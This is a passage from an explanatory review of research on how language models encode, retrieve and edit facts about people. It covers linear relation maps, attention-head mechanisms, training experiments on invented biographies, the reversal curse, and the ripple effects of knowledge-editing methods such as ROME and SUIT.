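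For Jordan: Ws = (2, −2), and adding b gives (2, −1), so "basketball" wins.

For Messi: Ws = (−1, 1), and adding b gives (−1, 2), so "soccer" wins.

Because of the zeros in W, nationality doesn't affect the output, though a different matrix could extract it from the same two vectors. The offset b is the same for everyone, and it would make the answer "soccer" for a person whose vector was (0, 0). A linear map gives an answer for any vector, even that of a person the model has learned nothing about, which may be one reason models produce made-up facts about such people.

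Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, not all of them about people, by checking how often the map and the full model produced the same first token for new subjects. Agreement exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the relations. In GPT-J it was 78 to 81 percent for an athlete's sport, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 41 to 46 percent for a person's occupation. The maps did much worse when applied to the embeddings instead of the enriched vectors, so they were not just associating particular name tokens with particular answers.

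They also ran the maps backwards. To change a person's attribute from o to o′, they added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the person's vector, using an approximate inverse because small errors in W can otherwise swamp the result. In the invented example, changing Jordan's vector from (2, 1) to (−1, 1) gives him Messi's sport and leaves his nationality alone. In GPT-J, an edit of this kind made the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Such edits succeeded about 90 percent of the time for sports and 55 to 58 percent for occupations. The model therefore uses the information that the map reads, at least for relations like these.

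For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. The linear methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer. Many biographical facts, such as who someone's parents or spouse are, have answers of this type. Popovič and Färber (2026) report in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how well a probe performs on it and how concentrated the relevant features are in single attention heads.

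A linear map works well for sport, which Jordan shares with thousands of people, and fails for attributes where hardly anyone else has the same answer. This matters for separability because the map may return "basketball" for Jordan based only on his membership of a group. The number of possible answers can't fully explain the pattern, though, because occupation also sorts people into groups and the map does only moderately well there.

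The linear maps can also detect facts that a model encodes but does not output. In one experiment, GPT-J received prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time, while the linear map ranked it first 54 percent of the time. Similarly, a model that no longer outputs a fact about a person may still encode it.

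### Adding up the evidence

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that the model relies at least partly on a simpler mechanism, in which some parts of the model promote facts about the person regardless of the question, and others promote plausible answers to the question regardless of the person. The correct answer scores highest because both promote it.

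A model gives every possible next token a score before it converts the scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, the score is also a sum of contributions from each attention head and MLP, apart from a rescaling step. Here are some invented contributions for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Next word | Support from the name | Support from the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
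| basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| golf | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The name alone cannot decide between "basketball" and "NBA", and the question alone cannot decide between three sports. Their sum gives a clear winner.

Chughtai and colleagues mostly studied Pythia 2.8B, the model in which Google DeepMind researchers had looked for the neurons that recall athletes' sports. They calculated how much of each head's contribution came from the words of the name and how much from the words of the relation. They called a head a subject head if the name contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and a mixed head if it drew on both.

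The best evidence that one retrieval route doesn't depend on the question is that this route sometimes promotes irrelevant facts. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head strongly promoted "basketball". Irrelevant facts also rank high in the model's final scores. For a prompt about which league Jordan plays in, the model ranked "NBA" first, but it also ranked "United States" seventh out of tens of thousands of tokens and "Chicago Bulls" in the top 40. The NFL, the American football league, came tenth, which a route that promotes leagues in general would explain.

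Relation heads promoted many answers of the right type, and mostly the same ones regardless of the subject. Patching the most important of these heads did not reduce performance on average, which is further evidence that they do not need information about the subject. The MLPs at the final position also raised the scores of many sports, without particularly favouring the correct one.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are partly arbitrary. They used only 106 prompts, mostly about facts with a limited set of answers, such as sports and countries. They found the same types of head in three other models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. They did not measure how much each mechanism contributes to the final answer. Their account is compatible with selective extraction, because the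 question can influence how strongly a subject head attends to the name.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a newer and more capable model. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, it reaches "basketball" by parallel routes. Features specific to Jordan promote "basketball" in particular, while the question's mention of a sport activates "say a sport" features, which raise the likelihood of any sport's name. These routes supply the answer once the model's recognition of Jordan has switched off its default refusal.

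The generic "say a sport" route alone would explain why the model named a seemingly random sport for the unfamiliar Michael Batkin after researchers suppressed its refusal. Without the Jordan-specific route, the model should also name a seemingly random sport for Jordan. Removing the "say a sport" route would probably impair more answers, because questions about every athlete may depend on it.

### One bundle or separate facts

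A model could store Jordan's attributes together, so that damaging the stored fact about his sport would also damage the one about his birthplace. It could also store each fact separately, in which case an engineer could remove one and leave the others intact.

While a model processes a prompt, it seems to hold many of a person's attributes together. When the name comes first, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model processes "Jordan" before the words that specify which fact is needed. Loading many facts into the name's vector would make the right one likely to be available later, and it would explain why Montana's vector contained so many related words. Hernandez and colleagues also applied two of their linear maps to the same activations for Bill Bradley, a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. One map gave predictions about his sport and the other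 about his university.

Facts that the model loads together may still come from different weights. Causal tracing cannot show whether they do, because restoring the name's vector restores every attribute in it. In the neuron-level study of Pythia, ablating single neurons had almost uncorrelated effects on nine facts about Jordan, which suggests that the model stores them separately. But suppressing the entity cell for Obama damaged recall of facts about him generally, which suggests that they share some mechanism. Both results can be right if an early step identifies the person and later steps add separately stored facts, although the studies used different models.

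Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to retrieve a single fact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the vector at the name after successively later layers until the model could answer correctly (in this example, "German"). On average, Llama needed no further processing at the name after about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen needed none after about layer 8 of 36.

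Next, the researchers searched for a minimal set of layers before that point. They passed Merkel's vector only through the layers they were testing, and in the other layers they used activations from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need Merkel's information in the skipped layers. A typical fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and these layers were often not adjacent. In about 80 percent of cases, the researchers found another set that also worked, usually a longer one that ended deeper in the model.

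Each fact therefore can't simply be assigned to one layer. The result doesn't show that every necessary layer stores part of the fact, since some may only convert information into a form that later layers can use. The backup routes may be inactive when nobody interferes with the model, but they matter for deleting a fact about a person, since blocking the usual route may leave another one open.

Hochman and colleagues found signs that different relations use different layers, which would suggest that each fact is stored separately. However, they describe the differences as inconsistent, and they compared relations in general rather than several facts about the same person. A more direct test would compare Merkel's native language, birthplace and profession. If retrieving all three required the same layers, and retrieving the same facts about Gates required different ones, that would suggest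 her attributes are stored together.

Some of these answers may not require information about the particular person. "Angela Merkel" looks like a German name, so a model could answer "German" from general patterns in names. This may help explain why so little processing is sometimes enough. A better test would use someone with a German-sounding name whose first language is English, because guessing from the name would give the wrong answer.

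Hochman and colleagues also checked whether the model first works out who the person is and then looks up the fact. They copied vectors from the necessary layers into a separate prompt, which covered many kinds of entities and was designed to make the model write the full name of whatever the vector represents. The full name appeared for only 12.9 percent of the facts in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen. The vectors may contain an identity that this method cannot read, but a model may not need a complete representation of Merkel before it can retrieve her language.

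The attention heads that finally extract an attribute seem to specialise in kinds of fact rather than in people. One head in Pythia extracts "basketball" from the vectors of different players but extracts no sport for the physicist Stephen Hawking. Deleting that head to remove Michael Jordan's sport would probably impair recall for other basketball players too. Removing only the fact about Jordan would require changing what the earlier layers write into his vector.

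## How training determines what is stored about a person

The information that the early layers add to the vector at a person's name depends on the model's training text. A model can still fail to answer a question about someone who appears in that text hundreds of times. Researchers can't check everything the internet contains about a real person, so they have studied this failure by training models on text about invented people.

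One of these invented people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 and worked for Meta Platforms. A model has memorised her biography if it can complete the sentence "She had a professional role at" with "Meta Platforms". It holds an extractable fact if it can answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" without the biography in its prompt. It has two-way knowledge if it can also name her when asked who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996.

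### A hundred thousand invented people

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of Anya and 99,999 other invented people. Each person's employer determines the city where they work, but all other attributes (name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer) were drawn separately at random from lists. Anya's name and university therefore give no clue to her employer, so a model cannot guess it as it might guess Angela Merkel's native language. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses these biographies partly because the separately drawn facts cannot be derived from one another.

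Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. If the sentences can come in any order, there are 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, possible biographies of Anya. In the basic version of the experiment, the model was trained on only one of them. That biography gave her name once, at the start, and listed her attributes in the same order as everyone else's, beginning with the birth date.

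The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. One model, with 124 million weights, went through the whole collection 540 times. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. If Anya was in the second half, the model had been trained on her biography and on questions about other people's employers, but never on a question about hers.

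The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99 percent of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about people in the second half. Using a larger model and 1,350 passes through the text did not solve the problem. The model did best on birth dates, the only attribute that came straight after the name, with 33 percent correct.

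### Why varied wording helps

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed what the model read about each person and left the rest of the training the same.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order for everyone | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
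| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

In the basic version, Anya's name, birth date, birthplace, university and subject all come before "Meta Platforms". Several combinations of these details identify her, and training rewards the model for using any of them. If it relies on the birth date and university, it will not produce the employer when a question gives only her name. When the sentence order varies, the employer follows different sentences each time, and her name is the only cue that always comes before it. Shuffling the sentences only once does not help because the training data still contains just one fixed text about Anya.

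Probes supported this explanation. The researchers trained these nearly linear classifiers to read each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed text per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time until the words immediately before the employer, where it became almost perfect. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled texts per person, the probe was 99.9 percent accurate before any attribute had appeared. A second set of probes, given only the name, succeeded in much the same cases in which the model answered questions correctly. A fact is therefore extractable when the model can produce it from the name alone. Retrieval also begins at the name in models trained on ordinary text.

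Some facts about a person remain attached to something else. The models did worst on the city where someone works, which the employer determines. A model can learn that Meta is in Menlo Park without linking Menlo Park to Anya, who works at Meta, so the city where she works may be stored as a fact about her employer.

### How celebrities help everyone else

Text describes few real people in many different wordings. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied, shuffled biographies each, while people in the original group kept one each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4 percent without the celebrities to 86.8 percent with them. In a more realistic version, where another language model wrote the biographies, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

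The text about the original group was the same in both cases, so the model must have learned something from the text about celebrities that it could apply to everyone. Probes suggested that it had learned to link people's attributes to their names, since the original group's attributes had become easier to read from their names. Replacing the celebrity text with ordinary English from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so training on more English text was not enough.

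This is evidence against one sense of separability, in which a network could learn about individuals without learning about people in general. Without the celebrities, the model memorises Anya's biography but cannot use it to answer questions until celebrities are added to the training data and it learns a general way to store biographies. In a similar experiment, the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the initial training instead of saving them for later. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with one fixed text per person.

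The experiments also show that a model can learn general facts about people without learning about real ones. These models were trained only on invented biographies, yet they learned that people have birthplaces and employers well enough to answer questions about both.

Even the people with a single biography were not rare in the usual sense, because the model read that biography hundreds of times. A model has much less to learn from when a real person is mentioned once on one web page.

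### The reversal curse

A model that can answer any question about Anya may still be unable to name her from a description. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with celebrities and their parents. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named them 79 percent of the time. When given the parents' names and asked for the celebrities, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though a question counted as correct if any of ten attempts was right. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son.

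The researchers call this test tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from. OpenAI may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. Pfeiffer is also much less famous than her son, so the model may not have recognised her name.

A second experiment avoided these problems by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that all kept the name and description in the same order.

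| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put a person's name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Paraphrasing the training sentences did not help, so varied wording can enable a model to recall the description from the name without enabling it to recall the name from the description.

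The second row shows that knowledge about a person is keyed to whatever came first in the training text, which is not always the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies all started with the name, so the name became the key. If every sentence about Anya had ended with her name instead, a model might name her from a description but be unable to answer questions about her.

A test of two-way knowledge also needs a question with only one correct answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid reversal. About 380 of the 100,000 invented people work for Meta, so a model that doesn't answer "Anya" to "Who works for Meta Platforms?" has not made a mistake. A question that gives both her birth date and her birthplace almost certainly has only one correct answer.

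### Why facts have a direction

Most language models learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Anya's husband is Leo". Berglund and colleagues suggest that training changes the representation of Anya so that it helps to predict Leo. This step doesn't require the representation of Leo to help predict Anya.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a simplified transformer with one layer. Given a name x and a relation r, the model's score for an answer y is

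score(y) = ½ W(y, x) + ½ W(y, r)

where W(y, x) is the weight from input x to answer y. Learning that Anya's husband is Leo increases W(Leo, Anya). To name Leo's wife, the model needs a high value of W(Anya, Leo), which is a different weight. Ma and colleagues showed that training in one direction leaves Anya's score equal to that of every other possible wife.

Their remedy is to add statements that seem to contain no new information, such as "The name of Leo is Leo". These increase W(Anya, Anya) and W(Leo, Leo). In this simplified model, training favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when a matrix has a simple pattern. For example, if the three weights that training has increased are each 1 and W(Anya, Leo) is 0, the nuclear norm of the four weights is about 2.24. If W(Anya, Leo) is also 1, all four weights are equal and the norm falls to 2. Training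 therefore favours the solution that includes the reverse fact.

In a real model with one billion weights, this method raised accuracy on reversed husband–wife and parent–child questions from about zero to nearly 50 percent. But the statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The researchers had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", in which Alice is already the answer to a question about a wife. Accuracy also depended on name length, falling to 10 percent for three-token names.

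Other remedies train the model more explicitly in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that larger datasets do not remove the problem because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It attributes the curse to word order rather than to a failure to understand, for example, that "wife" is the inverse of "husband".

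Models can also learn by filling in hidden words, which sometimes requires them to predict an earlier name from later text. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two such methods on invented celebrities, and the models answered 86.4 and 45.0 percent of reversed questions correctly. Accuracy fell to zero with both methods when the name that the reversed question asked for was never hidden in training. But filling in words can make other facts harder to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained this way often learned to predict part of a city's name from the rest of it, instead of linking the city to the person.

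Even a model that can recall a fact in both directions may store it as two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. Using a linear probe, they also found no distinctive relationship between the two that would suggest a general operation for reversing facts. The analysis covered few facts and cannot rule out a non-linear connection, but it suggests that deleting a model's record of Leo as Anya's husband might not stop it from naming Anya as Leo's wife.

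### How often a person appears

Within each group, the invented people all appeared equally often, but the internet contains far more about some real people than others. To measure the effect, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of many quiz questions. A document was relevant to the question of where Dante was born if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25 percent of the questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000.

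For a model to learn a fact about a person, the person's name and the fact have to appear in the same document. A model would not learn where Anya worked from a thousand pages that named her but not her employer. Among questions with fewer than five documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy.

Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder. To rule this out, Kandpal and colleagues took a sample of questions, removed the relevant documents (about 30 percent of the training text), and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell much more on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The number of relevant documents therefore affects what a model learns, much as the number of pictures of someone affects whether an image generator can reproduce their likeness.

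Counting documents takes a lot of computation, and is impossible when a company keeps its training data private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by choosing facts at random from 16 relations in Wikidata and putting each into a template. Page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data, but they predicted accuracy for almost every relation.

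The exceptions tended to be relations whose answers a model can often guess. For example, popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about countries, because a name can reveal the country, but it mattered more for occupations, which are harder to guess. An average score on PopQA therefore combines knowledge about individual subjects with generic knowledge about names, especially when the subjects are obscure.

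### Rare people and larger models

On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15 percent, one with 20 billion scored 16 percent, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored 19 percent. Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mainly improves their knowledge of popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did know more rare facts, but the improvement was so slow that a model would need at least a quadrillion weights to do well on them.

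Later results suggest that both studies underestimated how much larger models would store. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, covering people and many other subjects. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the article up to where the fact appears. This is close to a test of memorised text, so the model trained on one fixed biography of Anya would pass it, even though that model could not answer a question about her employer.

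The standard for counting a fact as known was stricter. The model had to answer four questions correctly in most of its attempts, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer immediately. When they could produce intermediate text ("thinking") before answering, they still could not recall 11 to 12 percent.

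The effect of popularity now appears mainly in recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent from the most-viewed fifth. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed. Rare subjects probably appear in fewer wordings as well as fewer documents, so this may be the same problem that Allen-Zhu and Li found with Anya. Calderon and colleagues could not inspect the training data to check.

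Thinking helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. It recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models built for thinking had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of those they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. For example, a model that had memorised Anya's biography could recite it from the beginning until it reached her employer.

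Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions. But the options include the name that the model could not recall. If a question about the person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 lists Anya as an option, a model can start from her name and check her birth details, which requires only the association from name to details.

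These results may be too optimistic about obscure people, since even the least-viewed Wikipedia page covers a subject that someone thought worth an article. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces a harder test, with 1,094 questions drawn from web text that models have probably seen little of. The test also checks whether a model can recall the different accounts that sources give of the same fact, which matters for people whose few mentions online disagree.

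## What changes when one fact about a person is edited

A trained language model doesn't update when facts about people change. A model trained before Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami will name the wrong club, and retraining it on newer text is expensive. Knowledge editing methods instead adjust a small part of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer. Here, the edit replaces (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) with (Messi, team, Inter Miami).

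Editing also tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. After editing Messi's club, researchers can ask the model where he lives, who his mother is and which club another player belongs to, and see which of those answers also changed.

### Writing a new club into the weights

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their idea that middle MLPs retrieve facts about a person at the last token of the name. An MLP's second weight matrix, W, multiplies the vector of neuron activations, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of neuron activations at "Messi", which identifies the subject, and the value is the output, which carries properties of that subject. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

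To find Messi's key, k*, they run the model on his name after 50 short random texts and average the activations. They then search for a value, v*, that makes the model continue a sentence about his team with "Inter Miami". The search penalises any change in how the model continues "Lionel Messi is a", which helps to keep him a footballer. The last step changes the matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

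The difference v* − Wk* is what must be added to the MLP's current output for Messi to produce v*. C measures how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ makes the edit depend less on directions that many keys share. The denominator ensures that the new matrix returns exactly v* for k*. "Rank-one" means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

Such an edit can also affect other people, and the effect is larger the closer their keys are to the edited person's. In an invented example that leaves out C, Messi's key is (1, 0), another footballer's is (0.6, 0.8) and a chemist's is (0, 1). An edit that adds a vector d to Messi's value then adds 0.6d to the other footballer's value and nothing to the chemist's.

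Facts about Messi himself are harder to protect. The model computes his key before it processes the words after his name, so the key is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention his team or his mother, and the edit adds d in both cases. Facts about his mother stay unchanged only if the search has found a d that later layers treat purely as information about his team.

ROME reliably makes a model give the new answer. In one benchmark, GPT-2 XL completed 99.8 percent of the edited statements as intended. MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions that hardly affect the outputs for a large set of unrelated keys.

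### What should follow from a transfer

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that an edit should be tested on related facts as well as the edited one. For example, updating Messi's team to Inter Miami after his transfer should also change his league and country of residence, but not his birthplace or mother.

If an edit changes a player's club, the new league follows from a fact about the club. The new country of residence follows from general knowledge about people, since players usually live near the club they play for. Working out this ripple effect takes both an individual fact and a general rule, so it is a useful test of how the network connects the two.

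The RippleEdits benchmark contains 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that change random facts and 1,000 that change facts about popular subjects. Most of the changed facts are deliberately false. The edit used to illustrate the benchmark's six criteria gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Update facts that the relation itself implies | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
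| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Reach the new fact from a different subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit to the person's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Keep other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
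| Relation specificity | Keep facts that do not depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same |

### Results since 2023

The original tests used models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited question itself, and only related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent over the six criteria. The edits usually held when a question used another name for the same person, with accuracy of at least 86.8 percent. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 percent on logical generalisation, about 38 percent on each kind of compositionality and 37.6 percent on relation specificity, which means the edited model got about three in five of the facts unrelated to the edit wrong.

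The logical consequences of an edit were harder to get right when the subject was famous. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, ROME scored 53.8 percent for logical generalisation on random subjects and 5.5 percent on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a popular subject has more facts that depend on the edited one.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This did better than any of the weight edits, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on a LLaMA model with seven billion weights. So the model could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt but not when it had been edited into the weights.

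Newer editing methods have improved some of these scores. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested their own method and two others on 100 edits to popular subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
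| Preservation | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The zeros probably occur because "The founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain the name Prince, so the activations at its last token do not match the key that the editor changed. If the model links the phrase to Prince only in a later layer, it does so after the edited weights have been applied. ROME's 38 percent on GPT-2 XL suggests that the failure is not inevitable, although an edit that made "Carminowe" likely after almost any prompt would also score well on this test.

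Small differences between methods' scores in the table mean little, because the scores may come from different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only the edits that pass an initial check. In its own tests of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the condition.

SUIT itself tests separability more directly than its ripple scores do. Park and colleagues computed keys for 10,000 entities, identified the directions the keys shared, and removed those directions from the key of the entity they wanted to edit. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the model still correctly answered 74.2 percent of questions about similar subjects with SUIT, compared with 31.0 percent with AlphaEdit and 28.2 percent with MEMIT. On these questions, 81 percent of the change AlphaEdit caused and 68 percent of the change MEMIT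 caused passed through the shared directions, compared with 2 percent for SUIT.

This is good evidence that a key has a part specific to the entity and a part shared with other entities, and that an editing method can mostly avoid changing the shared part. However, many of the entities were not people, and a quarter of the answers about similar subjects still went wrong. SUIT also did no better than AlphaEdit at relation specificity. It separates one subject from another, which does not help to separate different facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's siblings are and who his mother is.

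Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit did the most damage to facts that should have stayed the same, at 71.2 percent, although it is designed to protect other knowledge. It protects the outputs for unrelated keys, so it cannot protect a fact that the model looks up with the edited key.

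Their remedy is to use logical rules to list the related facts in advance, then plan all the changes together. On Llama 3 it scored 72.1 percent for logical generalisation and 72.4 percent for relation specificity, compared with 63.1 and 58.7 percent for the best existing methods. But in this comparison every method also edited the related facts. For Messi, that would mean giving the editor both his new club and his new country of residence. The scores measure how well an editor can write several connected facts at once, so they can't be compared with those in the table above, where the model had to infer the consequences itself.

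### Which facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something in the model that predicts whether an edit will spread. They used gradients. The gradient of an answer lists how quickly its probability changes as each weight changes, so it shows which weights matter for that answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts x and y:

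GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

In an invented model with two weights, the gradient of the probability for Messi's club is (1, 0), for his country of residence (0.8, 0.6) and for his mother (0, 1). Increasing the first weight by 0.01 changes the three probabilities by about 0.01, 0.008 and 0. The probability for his residence, which has a GradSim of 0.8 with his club, changes along with the club's, but the probability for his mother doesn't change because her GradSim with the club is 0.

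In GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model, GradSim correlated with how well ROME and MEMIT edits spread to related facts (coefficient up to 0.85). The data fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one. They caution that they have not shown that similar gradients cause facts to change together.

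When the researchers changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, the edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made "Syria" more likely for both. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". When the researchers edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the gradient similarity (GradSim) was close to zero and the edit hardly carried over. The weights can therefore store contradictory statements close together and the same fact in two languages far apart.

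GradSim did not predict what happened to facts that should have stayed the same. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that a measure of how far two facts move together in the weights was associated with wanted changes but only weakly with unwanted ones. Unwanted changes were more common when a fact's key lay close to the edited key, or when many facts that should have stayed the same had keys close together. These are correlations too, but they suggest that different properties of the model govern whether the wanted changes follow and which facts change when they should not.

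### From ripple failures to separability

Ripple failures seem to show that a model keeps individual facts apart from general rules about people. The argument goes like this:

1. If a model worked out where Messi lives from his club and a rule about footballers, changing his club would change its answer about where he lives.
2. An editor such as ROME changes the club that the model has stored for him.
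3. The answers to related questions often fail to follow.
4. The model must therefore store those answers as separate facts about him, and its general rules play little part in recalling them.

There is strong evidence that related answers fail to follow from an edit, but most of the failures don't suggest that the related facts are stored separately. A separately stored fact should survive the edit, so the model should still place Messi in France. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of three models and found that, after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In the rest it produced something like "unknown", a wrong object or unrelated text, which looks more like damage from the edit than a separately stored fact.

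The opening claim also needs qualifying. Plenty of text states where Messi lives, so a model might remember the answer and also be able to derive it. The "Imagine that" prompts show that the model has the rules and can apply them, but not whether it normally uses them for someone as famous as Messi.

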